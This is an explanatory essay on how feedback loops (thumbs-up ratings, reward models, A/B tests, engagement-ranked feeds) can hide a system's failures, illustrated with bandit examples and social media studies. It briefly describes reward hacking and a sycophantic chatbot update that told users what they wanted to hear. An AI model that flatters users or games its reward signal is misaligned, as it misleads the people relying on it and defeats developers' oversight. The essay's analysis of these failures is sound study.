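# Why Systems That Learn from User Feedback Can Miss Their Own Failures

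## How a system learns from user feedback, and what checking from the inside means

Companies that run chatbots, coding assistants and social media feeds use people's reactions to these systems' outputs to train the next version and to judge whether it is better. This cycle is called a feedback loop. It is cheap, uses real requests instead of invented ones, and catches many mistakes, because people complain about broken code and scroll past dull posts. But it can also make a bad version look good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that users liked in trials but that the company withdrew within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

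### One reply on its way through the loop

Suppose a tenant pastes her lease into a chatbot and asks how much notice she must give before moving out. The chatbot answers, in two friendly sentences, that one month is enough, but the lease requires two months. She taps the thumbs-up button and closes the window.

The company logs the exchange together with her tap. The tap is explicit feedback, a verdict the user gives on purpose, as are hearts and choices between two replies shown side by side. Implicit feedback is what a company infers from behaviour that had another purpose, such as coming back the next day or keeping a suggested edit in a file. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds asking for a fresh answer and closing the tab. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, list the signals they tried for the chat characters that Meta runs on Instagram,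 WhatsApp and Messenger: "love" and thumbs-up reactions, thumbs-down, written comments, and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. In the end they relied on only the thumbs-up and the ten-minute return to pick training examples.

Next the company has to turn the log into scores it can optimise. New replies have no reactions yet, so engineers train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an output, and use its predictions as the scores. The usual method learns from pairs of replies to the same request, where somebody preferred reply A to reply B. The reward model gives each reply a number r, and training adjusts these numbers until σ(r(A) − r(B)) fits how often people choose A. (σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1.) If the scores are equal, the model predicts that people will choose A half the time. If A scores one point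 higher, the prediction is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. For single taps, Nie and colleagues train a simpler predictor that estimates the probability of a reaction such as a thumbs-up. The tenant's tap is used at this stage as another example of somebody liking a short, confident answer about a lease.

The next step is to change the policy, which is the system's current way of choosing what to output. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trying outputs and scoring the results. The policy produces replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high scorers more likely and the low scorers less so. Lambert introduces the idea with a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random, earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and over many trials settles on a sensible rule. With language models, engineers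 usually maximise the expected score minus β times a measure of how far the new policy's output probabilities have moved from the old ones. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, and a small β lets it move further to raise the score. A simpler method, which Nie and colleagues also use, is to generate several candidate replies, keep the highest scorer if it clears a threshold, and train the model to imitate it.

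The last step is to compare versions. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares their reactions. Nie and colleagues typically send 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the old one, then measure the results over a week. They look at how regularly people in each group used the product and how much the active users used it, and express each as a percentage gain over the old version. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the version itself. The test can therefore show whether the new version caused more taps and visits, but not how valuable those taps and visits are. If the new version wins, the company deploys it, and users' reactions to its replies are used in the next round.

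The tenant learns about the second month when her landlord keeps part of her deposit, well after the week of testing ends. Unless she goes back to that conversation to complain, the log still holds a thumbs-up.

### What a reaction can carry

Each step above relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Some of the trouble with proxies is ordinary noise, and implicit feedback has a lot of it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may not copy a reply, so the absence of copying isn't necessarily a complaint, and that different replies draw feedback at different rates. A joke is more likely to get a heart than a correct table of figures. Even a clear signal can be ambiguous, since someone who writes again within ten minutes may be enjoying the conversation or correcting a mistake. *User Feedback in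 Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looks for feedback in what users write next, and describes it as useful for understanding users but noisy as a signal to learn from.

Statistics can solve some of these problems, but more data and better corrections cannot change the fact that a reaction carries no information the user did not have, as *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) points out. The tenant asked because she did not know what her lease required. A million tenants in her position would tap the same button for the same reason, and the average of their taps would be very precise but no more informative than hers. Kongsilp also notes that politeness can keep a reaction from showing what the user does know. People thank an assistant for trying even when they know it failed, and a system that treats thanks as a sign of success then learns to repeat the failure.

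Optimisation makes these gaps matter more than they would in a survey. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which training makes outputs that score high on the measured reward more likely while the true objective gets worse. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. If users give more thumbs-up ratings to confident answers than to hedged ones, whether or not the answers are right, training on those ratings makes the system answer more confidently.

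Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, and the difference affects which tests are useful. An overfitted model does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new examples of the same task, so testing it on new examples reveals the problem. In what Lambert calls over-optimisation, the model improves at the measured task, even on new examples, but the measured task is the wrong one. New reactions from real users can still show that a reward model mispredicts those users, but not that the users themselves misjudged the reply, as the tenant did. Retraining the reward model every round may not help either, because according to Wang and colleagues, a policy and its evaluator that adapt to each other often come to share blind spots instead of removing them.

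### Whose check, and on what evidence

An internal check uses only signals that the feedback loop produces, while an external check uses evidence that the system's outputs did not shape. It does not matter who carries out the check. Counting the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on the chatbot's answer is an internal check. Comparing the answer with the lease is an external check, because the lease's figure of two months was written before the chatbot replied.

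In ordinary use, "internal" tends to mean "inside the company", and much of the debate about overseeing AI concerns that other question. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe a structural conflict of interest, since a developer racing for market position also decides whether its own system is too risky to release. Setting up an audit team in-house solves only part of the problem. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that staff may lose their independence if they audit controls they recently helped to design. An external audit, an examination by people who do not answer to the developer, removes the conflict of interest. It may or may not change the evidence. All four combinations exist:

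| | Evidence from the loop | Evidence the outputs did not shape |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker answers to the developer** | A company's A/B test on its own users | A company's test on questions with fixed answers |
| **Checker does not answer to the developer** | A public site where visitors vote between models | A government institute's tests before release |

Before OpenAI releases a model, it runs small A/B tests and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, all of which are reactions to what the model wrote. Nie and colleagues at Meta also test their models on standard exams in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Meta's own staff mark these exams, but the correct answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on how charming the reply is. Arena, a public site that Lambert describes, shows visitors answers from two models and lets them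 vote. The competing developers don't cast the votes, but visitors who can't tell a wrong answer from a right one may well still prefer the wrong one if it is more pleasant. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are outside the developers, and they test models before release on their own tasks instead of relying on user reactions. Brundage and colleagues credit such tests with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before launch.

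Annotators, whom companies pay to compare replies, are harder to classify. In the system that Nie and colleagues describe, they supply the main reward signal by ranking replies according to how engaging they are. Annotators are trained, unlike ordinary users, but they react to the reply just as users do, so a check that rests on their rankings is internal. The distinction depends less on the annotator's expertise than on what the annotator consults, so an annotator who consulted the lease would be carrying out an external check.

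Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, make a related distinction. They grade audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how hard the evidence would be to falsify, and whether the auditor and the audited system share components such as the underlying model. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints the auditor but the auditor relies on the agent's own account of its actions, the audit scores 3 for control and 0 overall. This scheme is useful because it shows that changing the auditor is not enough by itself. But its evidence grade measures resistance to tampering, and user reactions can mislead even when nobody has tampered with them. A log of thumbs ratings with the best available cryptographic seals could earn the top evidence grade and still contain the tenant's tap, which is authentic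 but misleading.

Evidence from outside the loop also has to be about the right property. A mathematics exam, for example, will not show that a model flatters people. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the phrase "well-attested irrelevance" for what a badly designed audit produces when its independence is high.

### Why feedback cannot correct itself

Reinforcement learning can recover from a bad start, but Schaul (2024) argues in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* that more rounds of learning do not fix a faulty signal: "what can self-correct is behaviour given feedback, but not feedback itself". Schaul considers a learning agent in a closed system, one that takes in nothing from outside. An observer outside the system holds the true purpose and can see how well the agent does, but cannot send that judgement in. The agent must therefore learn from a proxy inside the system, such as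 a reward function or a critic, and its corrections all aim at a higher proxy score. If the proxy departs from the observer's purpose, the system contains nothing to compare the proxy with, and further learning moves the agent's behaviour further from that purpose.

If someone mounts the sensor of Lambert's thermostat directly above the heater, the sensor reaches 70 degrees while the room is still cold, and the thermostat still earns its points. With more training, it gets better at keeping the sensor warm. A second thermometer across the room would quickly reveal the fault.

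A chatbot with many users is not a fully closed system, because they bring in new information every day. Schaul grants something like this. He treats human preferences as "aligned by definition" and locates the danger in storing them in a reward model, which training can then exploit. On that view, fresh reactions from real people solve the problem, and they largely do for anything users can judge, such as whether a joke is funny. But preferences are "aligned by definition" only if what people prefer when they tap a rating is what the developer wants for them, which was not true in the tenant's case. Together with Kongsilp's limit, that case leaves a narrower version of Schaul's argument, in which the loop is open to whatever users know and express but otherwise as closed as the system in his thought experiment.

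Schaul sets a further condition, which he calls coverage. A learning agent's own behaviour determines which data it learns from, so it may never try the better option, and accurate feedback on the options it did try will not help. The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent deliberately tries options that currently look worse so that it can learn their results.

Whether a product that learns this way can catch a failure depends on how users react to the failure, compared with how they would have reacted to a sound reply to the same request. If they react worse, training makes the failure less common and an A/B test counts it against the new version. If they react the same way, training doesn't reduce the failure and the test shows no difference. If they react better, training makes the failure more common and the test shows an improvement. The tenant's thumbs-up probably belongs in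 this last group, since "one month" was better news than "two".

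## A minimal case: a learner that sees only the results of its own choices

The tenant in the lease example gave a thumbs-up to a wrong answer. A feedback loop can also go wrong when every reaction is accurate, because a system only gets reactions to the outputs it produces. An example with two options is enough to show this.

### Three unlucky trials

Suppose a help-desk program can handle a certain kind of request in two ways. Option A solves the problem 50% of the time, which the program's owners know from years of use. Option B is new and solves it 70% of the time, but nobody knows that yet. The program tries B three times, and from then on it uses whichever option has the better record.

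B needs at least two successes in its three trials to look better than A. The chance of no successes is 0.3³ = 0.027, and the chance of exactly one is 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.189. So with probability 0.216, or more than one time in five, B succeeds at most once and the program drops it. The program then gets no more results from B, so nothing can correct the low estimate. If B were instead worse than A but started with a lucky run, the program would keep using it, and further results would soon correct the high estimate.

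More trials make the bad start less likely, but even with nine instead of three, the program still drops B about 10% of the time. In the three-trial version, if the program keeps updating B's record after a good start, a later bad run can push that record below 50%, which raises the total chance of losing B to about 31%. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves general results of this kind for a wide range of short-sighted learners, including ones that are somewhat optimistic or pessimistic about options they have rarely tried.

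Nothing in the program's later records looks wrong. It forecasts that A will work half the time, and in the next 1,000 rounds A works about 500 times. The forecast is accurate, but B would have solved about 700 of the same requests.

### What exploration reveals and what it costs

The remedy is exploration. Suppose that after dropping B, the program still uses it in every twentieth round, or 5% of the time. The expected results over 1,000 rounds depend on how good B really is:

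| | B truly works 70% of the time | B truly works 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Never tries B again** | 500 successes | 500 successes |
| **Tries B in 5% of rounds** | 510 successes; B works 35 times out of 50 | 490 successes; B works 15 times out of 50 |
| **Always uses B** | 700 successes | 300 successes |

If B is the better option, 50 more trials will almost certainly show it, with only about a 0.3% chance that B's whole record, including the unlucky start, still falls below 50%. If B is worse, exploration loses ten successes per 1,000 rounds, compared with the 200 lost by wrongly ignoring a better B. Good algorithms also explore less as evidence builds up, so their total losses grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, while the stuck program keeps losing the same amount every round.

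Exploration looks worthwhile here, but *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) points out that the current user bears the risk of the worse option, mostly for the sake of later users, and that exploration also makes a system harder to build. When B is worse, exploration lowers the success rate from 50% to 49%, and a manager could easily mistake that drop for a fault.

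Training can also remove the habit of exploring. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen et al. (2026) trained language models on problems like this one and found that they often improved by sticking more closely to whatever had worked so far. The trained models gave up exploring too early and were more prone to early catastrophic failure than models without this training. Some learned by imitating UCB, a standard algorithm that favours options with little data, and went on to beat it by exploring less. Chen et al. recommend looking beyond average performance. The help-desk program does well in most runs, so a good average can hide the runs in which it gets stuck.

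### When no test on the logs can help

In one possible world, B works 70% of the time, and in another it works 30% of the time. In both, A works 50% of the time and the program now uses only A. The new entries in its log record only A's successes and failures, and every possible sequence of them has the same probability in both worlds. Any test, meaning any rule that turns a log into a verdict, will therefore return "B is better" equally often in both worlds, even though this is true only in the first.

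In general, if two states of the world give the same distribution of logs under the current policy, no test on those logs can tell them apart. This is true regardless of the sample size, the analyst's skill or the company's honesty. A million more rounds would make the estimate for A extremely precise but add no information about B.

The three early trials, one success and two failures, favour the 30% world over the 70% world by 7 to 3, and those odds stay fixed while the program uses only A. Once it tries B again, each success multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% world by 7/3, and each failure divides them by the same number. Together, 35 successes and 15 failures multiply those odds by about 23 million.

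Slivkins and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about learners that never explore. They call a false picture of the world a decoy if the option that looks best in it is actually inferior, yet gives exactly the results that the picture predicts. The 30% world is a decoy for the 70% world, because A is the best option in the 30% world and works half the time in both. The theorem applies to problems with a finite number of possible worlds. If a decoy exists, a learner that never explores has a nonzero, though possibly very small, chance of getting stuck forever. If there is no decoy, the learner eventually makes at most occasional mistakes.

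The theorem also shows when exploration is unnecessary. If the program knew in advance that the two success rates add up to 120%, it could work out from its results on A that B works 70% of the time. No decoy would exist, because every world that fits the results on A would have the same success rate for B.

Variety among users can sometimes replace deliberate exploration. Slivkins and colleagues note that a learner that never explores can succeed when requests differ enough and a simple linear rule connects each request to the result, because different requests lead it to use different options anyway. But the learner has to see that variety. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) study competing systems that each learn only from the users who choose them. Such a system can serve its own users well and the wider population very badly. They propose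 letting it query its competitors' models, and prove that this limits how badly it serves the wider population if the competitors are good enough, for example if one of them is a known market leader.

### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

Economists have studied this trap since at least the 1970s. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) describes a seller who doesn't know how many customers would buy at each possible price and learns only about the price he charges. (A "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine, so a two-armed bandit is a choice between two machines with unknown payouts.) Unlike the cruder help-desk program, this seller considers what an experiment would teach him and chooses the best plan given what he knows, but he can still settle on the wrong price for good. Later profits count for less than present ones, so after enough disappointing days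 at one price, another experiment with it costs more than he expects to gain.

A self-confirming equilibrium extends the idea to several people. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines it as a situation in which each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in actual play. Beliefs about situations that never arise can be wrong. For example, a firm may stay out of a market because it expects the existing seller to start a price war. The seller would not start one, but nothing reveals this while the firm stays out. In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, the firm would also have to be right about the price war. The help-desk program is in a one-player version of a self-confirming equilibrium, with a correct estimate for A and a wrong one for B that it never tests.

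Berk-Nash equilibrium describes a different kind of error, in which the truth is not among the possibilities the learner considers. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) explain in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that each player does what is best given their beliefs, and holds the beliefs that best fit the data among those they consider possible. The players' actions help determine the data. The measure of fit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average gap between the log-probabilities that the true process and a candidate give to the data.

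Esponda and Pouzo illustrate best fit with a fair coin. Suppose an observer considers only four possible chances of heads: 25%, 30%, 60% and 90%. After enough tosses, the observer becomes practically certain of 60%, the closest fit of the four, although about half the tosses come up heads. Counting the heads would reveal the mismatch. A Berk-Nash error can therefore sometimes be found in the existing logs by testing explanations the learner left out. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the learner's beliefs match the logs, so finding an error requires new actions or outside evidence.

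A company that treats every thumbs-up as a sign of a correct answer makes a Berk-Nash error, because it assumes from the start that a user, like the tenant, would never approve a wrong answer.

### A forecast that changes its own outcome

So far the missing information has concerned an option that the learner does not use. A forecast can also hide its own effect on the thing it predicts. Suppose a bookshop forecasts weekly sales of a novel and gives books with higher forecasts more space in the window. Ten people a week would buy the novel with no display at all, and the display adds half a sale for each copy in the forecast:

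outcome = 10 + 0.5 × forecast

If the first forecast is 0, the shop sells 10 copies. It retrains its forecast on that result, predicts 10, and sells 15. The next forecasts are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and after t rounds the forecast is 20 − 20 × 0.5ᵗ. The error halves each time, from 10 to 5 to 2.5, so the system appears to keep improving to anyone watching the error. At a forecast of 20, sales are 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so the error is zero and the forecast stops changing.

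The final forecast is correct, but it does not show that only 10 people would buy the novel without the display. While the forecast stays at 20, the logs are the same as those of a shop where 20 people would buy the book with or without the display, so the condition about indistinguishable worlds applies here too. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the same formula for a recommender system, in which a video's predicted watch time affects how prominently a platform displays it.

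*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data its own use produces, so that retraining on that data would return the same model. The bookshop's forecast of 20 is performatively stable.

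Stability is different from performative optimality, which means having the lowest prediction error of any model once each model's effect on the data is included. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers for their formula, the stable model forecasts a 72.2% chance of heads in one of the coin's two settings, and the coin does come up heads 72.2% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 75%, and the coin comes up heads 72.5% of the time. The optimal forecast is slightly wrong, but it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the error by more than the mistake raises it. Both concepts concern how accurate the predictions are, not whether the outcome is good for anyone, so the bookshop's zero error does not show that the novel deserves its place in the window.

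*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, a predictor can shape its data and still produce forecasts that no efficient test can tell apart from the real outcomes. Retraining doesn't always settle, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the model's influence on the data is weak enough and the measure of error is suitably well behaved. If each copy in the forecast added 1.5 sales instead of 0.5, the bookshop's forecasts would go from 0 to 10 to 25 to 47.5 and keep growing until the shop ran out of customers. Somebody would notice that, so a moderate influence may be easier to miss than a very strong one.

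Hardt shows how to calculate the forecast's influence from two rounds of retraining while the forecast is still changing. When the shop's forecast rose from 0 to 10, the next forecast rose from 10 to 15. The second increase is half the first, so each forecast copy adds half a sale. Subtracting 0.5 × 10 from the 15 copies sold leaves 10, the number the shop would sell without a display. Once the forecast has settled, both increases are zero and the calculation is impossible. The shop would then have to explore, for example by displaying the novel for a week as if the forecast were 16. Sales would fall from 20 to 18, and comparing the two results would give the same answer. The method assumes that nothing else changed in the meantime. If the novel won a prize that week, the shop could mistake the prize's effect for the display's.

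Hardt is more optimistic about retraining than this example suggests. If the display affects all books equally, a novel that would sell 10 copies by itself ends up at 20, and one that would sell 5 ends up at 10. The numbers are inflated but the order is right, which is all a shop needs for many purposes. Hardt proves that with suitable adjustments, retraining can recover this underlying pattern even when the model's influence is very strong. But he also shows that the pattern can change when influence varies from item to item. Suppose a second novel would sell 12 copies without a display, but each copy in its forecast adds only 0.2 sales. It settles at 12 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 15, so a perfectly accurate forecast ranks it below the first novel, which sells 20 with the display but would sell only 10 without it.

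### When users and the AI want the same thing

*Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) studies a simplified model in which users and the AI share the same aims. Failures in this model therefore cannot come from a conflict of interest, such as that between a company that wants sales and customers who want good books. Three difficulties remain: users adapt their behaviour strategically, prompts do not fully reveal what users want, and the developer retrains the AI "greedily", on whatever has worked so far, without exploring.

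They prove that two kinds of failure can follow. In the first, the system settles on an outcome worse than the best available equilibrium because it has explored too little to find a better one. This happens with positive probability for every choice of users, prompts and rewards in their model. In the second, which they call model deterioration, the system ends up strictly worse than it was before retraining began. This affects only some of those choices, but enough to be more than a mathematical curiosity.

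The help-desk program offers a rough parallel to each. It can settle on A without learning how good B is. If it had started with B, an unlucky run could have moved it to A permanently, with learning from feedback lowering its success rate from 70% to 50%. Nobody wanted a worse result or gained from it in either case. These results show what can happen in a simplified model and do not measure how often it happens in real products. Still, they suggest that making an AI's aims match its users' would not be enough to make its feedback reliable.

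Users may explore on their own, since someone who dislikes an answer often tries another prompt. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) examines this possibility in a model where each user makes several choices in a row and sees the results of everyone before them. Users then have a reason to experiment early so they can choose better later. This solves the problem at once in the special case where each option always gives the same result and users care only about their best result in two tries. The first user tries both options, and everyone afterwards knows which is better.

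When results vary by chance, giving each user more choices generally doesn't ensure that users keep trying the better option. For any fixed number of choices per user, there is a positive probability that users collectively give up on it after a few bad results. Each user explores only as much as is worthwhile for them, and after enough bad results they stop exploring. This holds whether users care about their total, best or worst result. The proof assumes that each try carries a small penalty and that everyone sees the full history. The result implies that someone other than the users has to provide the exploration.

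### A learner that counted plays and learned nothing

Exploration helps only if its results reach the learner. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a case in which the results did not. SuperLocalMemory is a program that stores and retrieves memories for AI agents, and one of its components was supposed to learn which search methods find the most useful memories. It used Thompson sampling, a standard form of exploration. For each option, the learner picks a random success rate from the range that still seems plausible, then uses the option with the highest pick. Options with little data have a wide range, so the learner regularly tries them.

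To track that range, the learner keeps two numbers for each option, α for successes and β for failures, and estimates the success rate as α ÷ (α + β). The developers examined three separate memory stores and found 5,657 recorded plays across 459 options. For every option, α and β had each grown by exactly half a point per play. The learner had recorded every result as half a success and half a failure, and no estimate had moved from its starting value.

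The cause was that two components, each working correctly, used different kinds of identifiers, so reports about whether an agent had used a memory never reached the learner. When no report arrived, the system filled in a neutral result. This was worse than recording nothing, because the learner treated each neutral result as real evidence and became more confident. Bhardwaj and colleagues write, "Neutral is a commitment, not an abstention." Suppose α and β both start at 1. One real success would raise the estimate from 50% to 67%. After 100 neutral results, α and β are both 51, and the same success would raise the estimate only to 50.5%.

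No error message appeared, and the system kept returning plausible memories, so users had little reason to complain. The play counts kept rising, which made the learner look active. An automatic check exposed the fault by testing whether each option's estimate had moved from its starting value after a given number of plays. It flagged every option as stalled. This counts as an internal check because it uses only numbers that the loop produced. It worked because the evidence was already in the stored data, whereas the help-desk program's records contain no new evidence about B.

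Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested the repair by changing only the identifiers. With the mismatch in place, 120 searches moved no estimates, but once it was removed, the estimate for every option in use moved. In a further control, the system recorded outcomes but received no reports of use, and no estimates moved, so the change came from the reports. They note that a controlled test does not prove that the learner works in everyday use. Their check also doesn't test whether the learner finds the best option. The help-desk program would pass it because three unlucky trials moved its estimate for B, even though the estimate moved in the wrong direction.

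## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

A social media feed chooses from millions of posts, whereas the help-desk program had only two options. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, people write about 400 million posts a day on Twitter, now called X, while each user reads only a few hundred. The feed learns from users' reactions to the posts it showed them and gets no data on the rest.

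### How a feed ranks posts and learns from the results

A feed's software first removes illegal material and gathers candidate posts for each user, then ranks them. Platforms want people to stay and see advertisements, but that goal is too general to determine which of two posts should come first. Most therefore rank by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes ten kinds of engagement that Twitter's model predicted in April 2023, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

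The feed multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

The weights can matter as much as the predictions. X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.054 = 0.154. A provocative political post with a 3% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.03 + 0.27 = 0.30. The political post ranks higher, although the user is over three times as likely to like the photo.

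The platform then logs what the user did and retrains the model on it. These logs can make exposure look like preference. Suppose a user clicks on one post in ten, whether it is about politics or gardening. If the feed shows her 90 political posts and 10 gardening posts, she will click on about nine political posts and one gardening post. A system that only counts clicks will rate her interest in politics much higher and show her even more of it. Dividing clicks by posts shown corrects this, since the rate is 10% for both topics. But the correction is harder if the gardening posts were also further down the page, where fewer people look, and it is impossible for a topic that the feed never showed her.

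### A simulation of the loop

The data mix what users wanted with what an earlier version of the system showed them, a problem researchers call algorithmic confounding. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) studied it with simulated users, whose real preferences the researchers knew because they had set them.

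Each simulated community had 100 users and gained ten new items per round. In every round, each user chose one item based on how appealing it looked and how high it was in the list. An item in tenth place had to look more than six times as appealing as the top item to be chosen over it. Users otherwise judged items well, seeing on average 98% of an item's value to them before choosing.

Chaney and colleagues compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that used everyone's true preferences. One of the four recommended whatever was most popular, and another inferred hidden tastes from the pattern of past choices. In one set of runs, each recommender trained once, after 50 rounds. In the other, it retrained every round after the tenth, using all the choices so far.

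The researchers measured how alike users had become by pairing each user with the most similar other user and dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same things, so the researchers compared each pair's overlap with what it would have been under ideal recommendations. When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly too alike and then drifted back to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, all four recommenders made users more alike than their tastes justified, and the effect kept growing without a matching gain in how much users benefited. The users who benefited least also tended to be the ones whose behaviour had converged most.

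A simulation with fixed tastes and one choice per round shows that the feedback loop can narrow what people consume even when they judge items well and nobody is trying to manipulate them. It is too simple to show how large the effect is on a real platform.

The same confounding affects the tests engineers use to choose between systems. A common test hides some past clicks and checks how well each system predicts them. Suppose the old feed put politics first, and a new one would put gardening first. The user might have loved the gardening post, but she never saw it, so the log contains no click on it and the test counts the new feed's choice as a miss. A close copy of the old feed does much better. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a film site whose public ratings many researchers use to test recommenders. The site recommends films by comparing users' past behaviour, so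 methods that work the same way will probably do well on its data. A feed tested this way can become performatively stable, like the bookshop's forecast, with accurate predictions about the posts it selected itself.

Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to record what the system recommended as well as what users did. Analysts can then give more weight to choices that the system made unlikely. In a preliminary trial with repeated retraining, this weighting made users less alike and increased their benefit.

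### Asking Twitter users what they wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues studied Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with 806 US users. Each user installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. This chronological feed served as the baseline because it reflects whom people chose to follow, without further ranking.

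Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They said what emotions each author seemed to express, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and how it changed their view of each side.

The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings of the chronological feed vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

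| Engagement feed compared with chronological feed | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
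| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The results in the last two rows are mixed. Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking chose, so engagement carried some information about what they wanted. But engagement was misleading for political tweets. The ranking chose angrier ones, and people wanted them less than those they would have seen in chronological order.

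Twitter's engagement figures could not have revealed how angry the tweets were, how readers felt about their opponents, or whether readers wanted more such tweets. In the company's own A/B tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological feed, so by that measure the ranking was the better product. A reply adds one to the count whether the reader is delighted or furious. Twitter could have measured the anger in the tweets by running a classifier over their text, but it would have had to ask readers about their feelings and preferences. The logs also contain little information about how people would respond to the chronological feed. In the 2023 preprint of the study, an average of only 2.35 of the top ten tweets were common to both feeds, so most of the ten most recent tweets had not made the ranking's top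 ten.

Readers reported feeling happier with the engagement feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall. They reasoned that platforms use A/B tests to find rankings that bring users back, and that users would return to a feed that made them feel good.

Survey answers are still reactions to tweets, so they are weaker evidence than a lease that existed before the chatbot replied. They were useful here because the survey measured something the ranking did not already optimise, and because people also judged tweets the ranking had not selected. The baseline is also flawed, because Twitter's ranking had influenced whom people followed over the years, and therefore what appeared in their chronological feeds. If the ranking had steered them towards angrier accounts, the comparison understates its effect.

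### Why a reply may be a poor vote

One reply to such findings is that people describe themselves as more high-minded than they are, and that their clicks show what they really like. Economists call preferences inferred from what people do "revealed" and those people report "stated", and have traditionally trusted revealed preferences more.

The 2026 audit by Epstein and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that explanation. They collected feeds from 715 US users of X in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the values posts expressed, such as caring, tradition or security, and compared these with the values each user had called important. The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values X's algorithm promoted correlated at −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23)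 than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Likes and reposts matched people's stated values well in both parties, but replies did not, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. This suggests that people's behaviour does not simply contradict their stated values. A plausible reason for the difference is that people often reply to object. Since X gives a predicted reply so much weight, an objection could bring the user more posts to object to. This explanation is tentative because the data on individual behaviour cover only 961 reactions from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues call for experiments to test it.

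### Changing the feed without the platform's help

An audit compares two selections of posts, but it cannot show how seeing one of them over time affects people. That requires an experiment, and for years only the platforms could run one. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to run one independently. The extension intercepted the feed that X sent to a participant's computer, passed the posts to a server for scoring, and displayed them in a new order. This added about three seconds when the page first loaded.

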